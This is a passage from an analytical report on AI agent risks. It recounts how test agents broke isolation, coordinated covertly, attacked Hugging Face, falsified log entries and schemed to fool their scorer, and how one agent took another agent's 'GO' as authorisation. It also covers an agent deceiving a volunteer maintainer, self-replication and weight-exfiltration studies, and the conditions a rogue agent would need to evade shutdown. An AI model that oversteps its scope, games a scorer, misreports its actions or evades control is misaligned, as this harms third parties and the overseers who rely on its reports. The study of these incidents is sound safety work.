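Such a calculation cannot prove the cause. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours knowing how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgement. A direct intervention gives better evidence. When the manager put one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole system, the share of patients caught by the team's programs was 26 percentage points higher on average, although the benefit varied between models. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

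In a second experiment, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance attracting readers against spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 points for Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points for the other models. Diffusion of responsibility explained this gap less well, and was a consistent explanation for only one model. A team's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from how capable its model is or from how it performed on another task.

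The same could happen in network defence. One agent might look for intruders, another isolate computers and a third write the morning report. Each could do its task well while none checked whether the hospital could still treat patients. The fault would resemble an omitted reward, but it would lie in how someone had divided the work. An operator could test for this by giving the whole job to a single agent with the same model and seeing whether the problem disappears.

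### Self-protection and power without malice

The remaining mechanism is the pursuit of convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any task, such as wider access and continued operation. This can happen without a faulty reward or a bad habit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that it does not require fear, ambition or hatred either.

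Suppose a defending agent earns 1 point for every hour it keeps a network free of intruders during a 100-hour exercise, and its operator plans to replace it after 20 hours. The agent can earn at most 20 points if it accepts the replacement, but up to 100 if it prevents it. This gives the agent an incentive to stay switched on, worth up to 80 points, even though it earns points only for keeping intruders out.

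The incentive depends on the details of the exercise, however. If scoring ended at hour 20, the agent would gain nothing by staying on. It would also gain nothing if it received credit for the network's condition under an equally good replacement. If the operator would notice any resistance and cancel all the agent's points, the agent would do better to accept replacement.

A trained agent may not act on an incentive, even a real one. It would have to know that it was going to be replaced, recognise that it could prevent this, and have the skills and access to do so. It would also have to choose its actions by weighing such incentives, which training does not guarantee. Earning points during training does not necessarily make an agent pursue points as a goal. If the agent never tried to prevent its replacement during training, it was never rewarded for doing so. Developers may also have trained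 it to accept being switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention.

This limit is only partly reassuring. An agent that plans well might work out a useful step the first time that step is available, just as it finds its way around an unfamiliar network. The argument is a reason to test for self-protection, but it cannot establish how often tests will find it.

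Training can affect how a model responds to a chance to gain influence. In one of Jose and Stastny's tests, a model works as an assistant at a trading firm and learns that the firm will give it a larger role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can fabricate the evidence. The models that had read the documents praising reward hacking scored worse on this test than other models that had learned to hack. All of them had the same opportunity to gain influence, so the incentive alone cannot explain the difference. This scenario, too, is artificial and makes the temptation obvious.

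Researchers could get better evidence of a subgoal by changing only the agent's incentive. They could give an agent the same job twice, once when a shutdown would prevent it from finishing and once when it would not. If the agent interfered with the shutdown only in the first case, across many different jobs and without any instruction to finish at all costs, self-protection as a means of finishing the job would be a good explanation. A single incident on a working network is much harder to interpret. An agent that collects passwords it does not yet need may be preparing for later tasks, or it may have taken an instruction to be thorough too literally.

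## What did the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. They went outside the scope their operator had set, like the hypothetical agent that strayed from a bank's network into another company's.

The case is unusually good evidence about the agents' motives because they wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI let outside researchers read it. A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, but these agents worked hard to disguise their actions from an automated scorer and apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, so they probably did not expect the scorer to read it.

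Two main accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which the company summarised in a shorter post. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### The test and the attack

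The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI turned off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and intended to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another.

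The agents got past their isolation, and some altered records of their own actions. From 8 July they shared information on an improvised message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already public.

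On 11 July the agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI's technical report says that they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud services and internal messaging. They also copied private data and put some of it in public datasets. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

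The attack did less known damage than an intruder with the same access could have done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and work out whether its customers' data had been exposed. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack.

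### The four causes OpenAI names

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to four kinds of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Reward hacking had appeared while OpenAI was training the internal model. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, briefly considered whether this was allowed, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings for such opportunities more and more often during one of the training runs behind the model. This is consistent with rewards having strengthened the behavior. However, OpenAI did not report a comparison with a similar model trained without the loopholes, and it says only that the training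 "may have contributed".

The evidence on persistence is stronger. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. Unsolved tasks may have come up more often partly because an agent that solves its task stops working and has less chance to find the board.

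ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved, some of which may be solvable. One possible explanation is that some models had passed impossible tasks by cheating, which was possible because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag.

Agents had begun communicating without permission during training in May, when one left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams using an official tool, and it thinks the agents carried this habit into tasks they should have done alone. The message board let them do much more. An agent that was running out of its computing budget passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Agents also developed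 rules for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan, though these often worked badly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, received none and went ahead.

OpenAI describes an exchange that shows the last cause, adopting goals from others, most clearly. An agent preparing to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Prompt injection by an enemy exploits the same weakness, but no enemy was involved here.

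### Were the agents after the answers or the scorer?

On 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part in the attack, it said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Its technical report still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents had a different goal.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that a correct flag would not be enough, because the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. So they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. Many hoped to find the scorer's code or useful records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face.

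Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Most of these agents had several motives, and the table shows the main ones.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
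| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the agents as motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 as motivated mainly by solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The categories also overlap, because an agent might want an old record either to copy the answer or to see how the scorer had treated it. The figures support the researchers' view that the scorer mattered more, but they are too uncertain to give a precise ratio.

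OpenAI's shorter account differs mainly in emphasis. It says that in many cases guesses about the scorer kept agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. Both sides agree that the agents guessed wrong. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed. OpenAI says the agents carried on "for no improvement on evaluation score".

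The difference in emphasis matters for prevention. If agents are mainly trying to get answers, their operator can keep the answers out of reach. But an agent trying to deceive its scorer will target whatever it believes is judging it, even if it is wrong. On a company's network, that might be the security log or the report that staff read in the morning.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on the altered records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people.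 Even so, an operator can no longer assume that an agent's log accurately records what it did.

### Access without self-protection

The agents' interest in access also fits well with the theory of convergent instrumental goals, which include wider access and continued operation. Two-thirds of the 100 agents wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. One of the main coordinators hoped to find other agents' hidden logs and thought that even records of failed attempts might contain something new.

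The agents' attitude to their own survival fits less well. The group needed to run experiments that could crash an agent or ruin its chance of passing, and some agents volunteered. One agent with a large remaining budget objected at first that it would forfeit its chance. It later wrote "Sacrifice rational" after deciding, under pressure from others, that its prospects were probably poor anyway.

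Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the correct flag too early, so they had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed none that only used the others' work without contributing. Wanting a high score on one's own task does not explain this behaviour. Training in teamwork might explain it, but the investigation did not cover that question.

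### Agents that knew, and agents that refused

In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The investigators' findings contradict the first of these claims. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their scope, and the investigators found none that had concluded it was part of the task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but pointed out that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too, and concluded, "We should continue." The investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for such statements, so it is unclear what share of the 700 agents knew the attack was out of scope.

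Carreira's remark is better supported by the evidence. There is little sign that the agents were trying to cause damage for its own sake. One found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided not to because of the ethical risk, though it kept using credentials it had no right to have.

Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others tried to stop the transfer of private data. But refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

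The agents' objections could also be inconsistent. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents for consent. Another vetoed the email on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected had apparently found the group's first way into Hugging Face.

No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it was not their job, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. This resembles what happened in the teams of Claude agents where each member left a problem to the others, although nobody has tested whether the cause was the same.

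These findings show that clear instructions can only achieve so much. An operator can correct a misunderstanding by explaining the scope better, but many of these agents had already understood the scope.

### How far can the investigation be trusted?

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or whether similar incidents had occurred.

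OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

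A more serious weakness is that AI did most of the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far too long for three people to read. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's innocent-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code was misleading. The investigators cannot rule out that it lied to them, though they saw no specific case of this. They had no access to the internal model that led the attack.

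These problems affect some findings more than others. Counts such as the number of messages are fairly reliable. That number comes from a copy of the message board, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their transcripts. Claims about motives are less reliable, as are claims that something rarely happened, such as attempts to avoid detection by people. If the analysing model interpreted the agents' actions too favourably, it would have missed such attempts.

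### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents had improvised a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.
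- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

A new message board was in use the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July crash had not understood what the first board meant, though other employees had known about it for weeks. The company also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

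When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. It had recorded more than 17,000 events and correctly concluded that autonomous agents had carried out the attack. It guessed that they ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Nobody seems to have considered that the attack might have come from a company's own test. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers.

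On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after another internal alert, the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day. The attacker had remained unidentified for nine days after the first break-in. During that time agents continued to attack OpenAI's internal systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

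The victim did not know whom to ask to stop the agents, and the operator did not know that it was the operator.

### A security failure or a warning about loss of control?

Some commentators see the case mainly as a failure of management and ordinary security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Elastic, a security company, writes that the attack on Hugging Face followed a "familiar" path and that its existing detection rules already watch for such behaviour. Elastic sells those rules, but OpenAI's own chronology also supports the view that management and ordinary security failed. It shows that OpenAI gave capable hacking agents impossible tasks, left its usual safeguards off and restarted the test two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.

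Others treat the attack as a warning of loss of control, in which an operator can no longer direct, correct or stop an agent. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the METR investigators, is headlined "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

Weak security explains why the attack succeeded, but not why hundreds of agents attempted it. With better barriers, OpenAI would still have had agents that knowingly went beyond their scope. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

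The evidence that OpenAI lost control of the agents is weaker. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and there is no report that the agents prevented it. There is also no sign of a hidden long-term plan. The agents had a narrow aim, and the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding human detection. The problem was more that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing than that it could not stop them. This is still a serious failure, because an operator without that knowledge has no reason to intervene.

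The behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI gave models the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents receive. Their tendency to attack outside infrastructure on ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This supports the view that ordinary precautions would have been enough. But even rare behaviour can cause trouble when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, especially if one agent's discovery can draw in hundreds of others.

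### A similar case in Britain

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". A second incident in the same month makes this explanation less comforting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks, again with the developers' filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Two of these actions occurred in one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

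In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It also had not told them to leave outsiders alone, whereas ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to one vulnerability. The incidents still had much in common. Agents from two developers persisted with hard tasks and went outside their scope, and one of AISI's agents left public messages that later agents found and used.

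Impossible tasks seem to have played a part in both cases. A mistake in AISI's instructions led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the intended limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing broken tasks would probably not stop the misbehaviour. AISI is less sure than OpenAI's investigators about what the agents understood. It cannot yet say when the agent that deceived the volunteer realised it was dealing with a real person, or how far it believed it was still in a fictional test.

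## Could a cyber agent keep going after its operators lose control of it?

A program doesn't need intelligence to escape its maker's control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm, or self-spreading program. Within 24 hours it had infected thousands of machines, about 10% of all computers on the internet, including some at military sites and medical research centres. The worm contained no instructions to destroy anything, but it kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected, and the extra copies slowed them until they were unusable.

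NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, and WannaCry together cost more than $14 billion, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025). Neither worm could adapt to what it found. A worm like this repeats the same few methods, so it runs out of victims once enough people fix the flaws it uses. WannaCry stopped even sooner, after Marcus Hutchins triggered a kill switch in its code.

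If defenders fixed the flaw an AI agent was using, the agent could look for another, and it could work out how to use unfamiliar kinds of machines. But it needs much more computing power than a worm. WannaCry's main file took up about 3.6 megabytes and ran on ordinary office computers. One open-weight model that researchers used in copying tests in 2026 takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 33,000 times as much, and they ran it on two specialised chips that rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Few of the computers a worm could infect would be able to run such an agent.

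### Can an agent copy itself?

Researchers have been testing for several years whether AI agents can copy themselves as worms do. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, make copies of itself and cope with new challenges. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues broke replication down into 86 tasks. They concluded that the leading models of the time posed no credible threat but were improving rapidly. According to UK AISI, the models were good at obtaining computing power but had trouble setting up copies of themselves on it and keeping their access.

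Those tests measured the steps separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested them in sequence. Agents were told to break into a test server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. OpenAI's models improved from 0% to 33% in seven months. The commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. These figures exclude attempts in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

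The copies could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the first instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment. In a separate series with a larger Qwen model, 19% of attempts at the first copy succeeded, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the targets also differed.

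All the targets were easy. Each server had one deliberate weakness, no layers of defence and enough computing power to run the model, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the real internet would be finding vulnerable servers that can run the model, because few have the necessary chips.

More recent results from Anthropic weaken that objection. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested models on the kind of hardware found in cheap household electronics, such as TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed for replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed the whole process,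 as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

The researchers had simplified these tests and removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman also think such an agent might spread slowly, taking days to double its numbers. If each doubling took three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month, whereas the Morris worm infected thousands of computers in a day.

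In the tests by Air and colleagues, the agents copied models because someone had told them to. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no agent try this without instructions in its evaluations, even as the success rate it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models have tried when researchers gave them a reason. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents which indicated that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

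### Five conditions for survival

An agent would need more than copies of itself to stay active for long. In March 2026 IAPS published a report on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which could run an operation unsupervised that would otherwise take about ten experienced hackers several months. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the report, points out that the abilities that make such an agent useful against an enemy's defences would also help it resist a shutdown. IAPS identifies five things an agent would have to manage if nobody supported it.

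To keep going, the agent would need machines that can run its model, software that turns the model's output into actions, and a network connection. The copying tests are the best evidence that an agent could set these up. Keeping them is harder, because a machine's owner may notice the heavy load on its chips or a very large file transfer and disconnect the machine. An agent that relies on a commercial model is even more vulnerable, because the provider can close the account.

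Copies of the agent in different places would also need to coordinate, sharing what they learned and avoiding interfering with one another. OpenAI's agents managed some of this during the attack on Hugging Face, though their rules for joint decisions often worked badly. If copies communicate, defenders can block the channel, use it to trace other copies or send false messages through it. Copies that stay silent are harder to trace but may disrupt one another's work.

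Resources are probably the hardest condition to meet for long. IAPS expects the first such system to need tens to hundreds of H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips used in data centres. Renting 100 of them would cost $6,000 to $9,600 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. IAPS cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. If that continued for three years, the daily cost would fall to between an eighth and a twenty-seventh of the original.

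There are early signs that an agent might seek money by itself. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to researchers linked to Alibaba. Nothing in that account suggests that the agent could have earned enough to pay for its own operation. Large computing providers also check their customers' identities, and agents failed such checks completely in tests that IAPS cites. An agent could avoid the check by using a stolen account, but the account's owner may notice the charges.

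To avoid shutdown, an agent would need at least one copy to survive every removal attempt. Defenders might have to find copies in several countries and on many companies' machines. This is a realistic difficulty, because criminal networks of hijacked computers have stayed active for years despite police action. The evidence that agents can resist shutdown is weaker and comes from artificial tests. An off switch would end the problem unless the agent had disabled it.

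The last condition is adaptation, because an agent that receives no updates has to keep up with defenders by itself. Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that agents in a test by Irregular, an AI security laboratory, replaced the model they were running on without being instructed to. This is evidence that agents may alter themselves, but not that the alterations would help them survive. IAPS points out that changing the software around a model takes fairly few resources but mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Retraining the model can add new abilities, but takes much more computing power and expertise. A bad change could also break the agent or reveal it to defenders, and its goals might drift until it stopped doing what made it dangerous.

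There seems to be no public evidence of an agent meeting all five conditions at once. IAPS thinks that early systems might die out before doing much damage. It also describes a possible later scenario in which rogue agents survive as "roaches of the internet" while the authorities keep their numbers down. However, an agent would not have to meet every condition alone, because a criminal could pay its bills or a state could shelter its machines.

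### A nearer danger than superintelligence?

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, are more alarmed. They argue that military cyber agents are a nearer route to catastrophe than superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Their argument has three premises:

- AI tools can already carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so the remaining work is mostly to connect them.
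- States have reasons to aim such agents at electricity, water and fuel supplies, and to deploy them before testing them fully.
- A rogue agent could go on copying itself and attacking, because software needs no fuel or munitions. A robot tank would stop when its supplies ran out.

The claim about existing tools has held up well. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent, and they thought agents were weakest at making autonomous decisions about the final objective. Exploit_agent has since broken into unpatched websites without human direction, but these are far easier targets than a country's electricity supply.

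States' motives are harder to judge. Dubber and Lazar argue that threatening infrastructure is a powerful way to coerce an enemy, especially for small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Such a state might want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. This is the most worrying case, because the operator would give up control on purpose. But the agent would deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it, and revealing how it works could help the enemy defend against it.

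States also have reasons for restraint. IAPS notes that they rarely try to do as much damage as they can, partly because they fear retaliation and harm to their own interests. But some are clearly interested in offensive agents. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption", according to Just Security, and the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme is mainly offensive. States are therefore likely to build agents that attack, but there is little indication here of how many will use them against water supplies.

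An agent needs chips and electricity, much as a tank needs fuel. Every chip has an owner and somebody pays for its power, so a rogue agent always depends on people who could cut it off if they knew it was there. But the agent is still easier to supply than a tank, because it may find what it needs on machines that are already running.

Dubber and Lazar expect the objection that copying large models would create enough network traffic to reveal the copies. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without being caught in time, and that an agent could save its full copies for places with computing power to spare. This answers the objection well for copying a model but less well for running one, because a thief can leave once the files have arrived, while an agent has to keep using chips for as long as it survives.

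An agent could hide on household devices, since few people monitor the workload of a TV box. But models that fit on such devices tend to be less capable, and they run slowly, so the agent that is hardest to find is probably not the one best able to attack a power grid. This trade-off may weaken over time. IAPS reports that a single gaming chip can run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Defenders will also have improved by then, although hospitals and small utilities often lag behind.

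Another objection is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without people. Dubber and Lazar respond that computers exchange data under well-defined rules, so an agent on a network faces less ambiguity than a robot on a battlefield. They add that NotPetya and WannaCry caused enormous damage even though they couldn't adapt. But those programs succeeded by repeating simple actions quickly, while an agent that has to make thousands of sound decisions has many more ways to fail.

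Even the worms' $14 billion is about a seventh of the $100 billion in losses that Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI experts counted as a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar argue convincingly that military cyber agents need fewer breakthroughs than superintelligence and will probably arrive first. They do not show how likely such an agent is to escape control, or that an escaped agent would do much more damage than the worms did.

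### How soon?

Forecasts of when such agents could exist rely on a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. IAPS treated a horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours by its count, as a rough sign that an agent could run a long campaign alone. It calculated how many times current horizons would have to double to reach that length, and estimated that this would happen between 2028 and 2030.

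In November 2026, METR reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 170 hours would take about 2.7 doublings. The table compares the IAPS estimates with two calculations that start from METR's 27-hour figure.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Target reached |
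|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours 34 minutes, software tasks, December 2025 | 192 hours | 4.9 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| 1 hour 20 minutes, cyber tasks, mid-2025 | 192 hours | 7.2 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| 27 hours, largely software tasks, November 2026 | 170 hours | 2.7 | 3.6 months | After about 10 months, in September 2027 |
| 27 hours, largely software tasks, November 2026 | 170 hours | 2.7 | 8 months | After about 21 months, in August 2028 |

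Using 192 hours as the target in the last two rows would add about three weeks to the shorter wait and six weeks to the longer one. The choice of doubling time matters much more. IAPS used the slower trend over several years, although METR (2026) had already published faster estimates for recent models in January. By its estimate, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days with a revised set of tasks and 109 days, or about 3.6 months, with the older set.

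The newer dates are also less comparable with the IAPS estimate for cyber tasks than they may appear in the table. The 27-hour figure comes mostly from software work, and AISI's horizon for hacking tasks was much shorter in 2025. An agent would also need every important skill at once, so the slowest skill to develop could delay it. These tests barely cover skills such as staying hidden for months.

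Succeeding half the time on a test is very different from surviving on a guarded network, where a single mistake can expose the whole operation. For GPT-5.2, the model behind the first row, the horizon falls from 6 hours and 34 minutes to 55 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. The risk of failure also accumulates. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each step would complete ten in a row about once in 1,000 tries. If it had a 1% chance each day of making a fatal mistake, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 days.

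Many copies would improve these odds, because the others could continue if one failed. For the population to keep growing, each copy must make, on average, more than one lasting copy before defenders remove it. Each would need more than three attempts at Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, or about 17 at a 6% rate.

A copy might well have time for that many attempts. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests by Air and colleagues, who cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder. But the tests always supplied a suitable machine, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. On the real internet, the agent would have to find each machine itself, and defenders who caught one copy could repair the flaw it had used and search for the others. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many lasting copies an agent can make while defenders try to stop it.

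## Could autonomous agents widen a conflict between states, and who answers for them?

An agent can escalate a conflict between states, raising its intensity or extent, even if nobody intends it and the agent never escapes from its operator. *AI-Cyber Operations*, a Just Security article by a researcher at IAPS, warns that agents sent against real targets could do far more harm than OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and might even set off a direct military confrontation.

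A conflict could escalate unintentionally if an agent's effects spread beyond its target, the victim blames the wrong state, or two agents react to each other faster than people can intervene.

### How a conflict could grow by accident

The effects of a cyberattack spread easily because countries share networks and suppliers. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces relied on. The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a member of NATO. The turbines kept turning, and Germany did not treat the attack as an act of war. An autonomous agent could make such accidents more likely because it chooses how to carry out a mission after its operator has approved it. An agent assigned to disrupt an enemy's railways, for example, might discover that they depend on a data centre in a neighbouring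 country and disable that instead.

Attackers also try to make victims blame somebody else. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Investigators often recognise attackers by their tools and habits, but tools and habits will probably become less useful as evidence if hackers in many countries run the same open-source agents on the same open-weight models. A victim can also identify the right state but misjudge its intentions. If a military's AI agent strays into a foreign water company's network, the government of that country has little reason to believe that nobody ordered the intrusion.

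Speed is a concern even with today's imperfect agents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable where about 50 experts discussed the risks. They thought even agents that can work alone for only a short time might speed up operations enough to create new problems of control, escalation and attribution.

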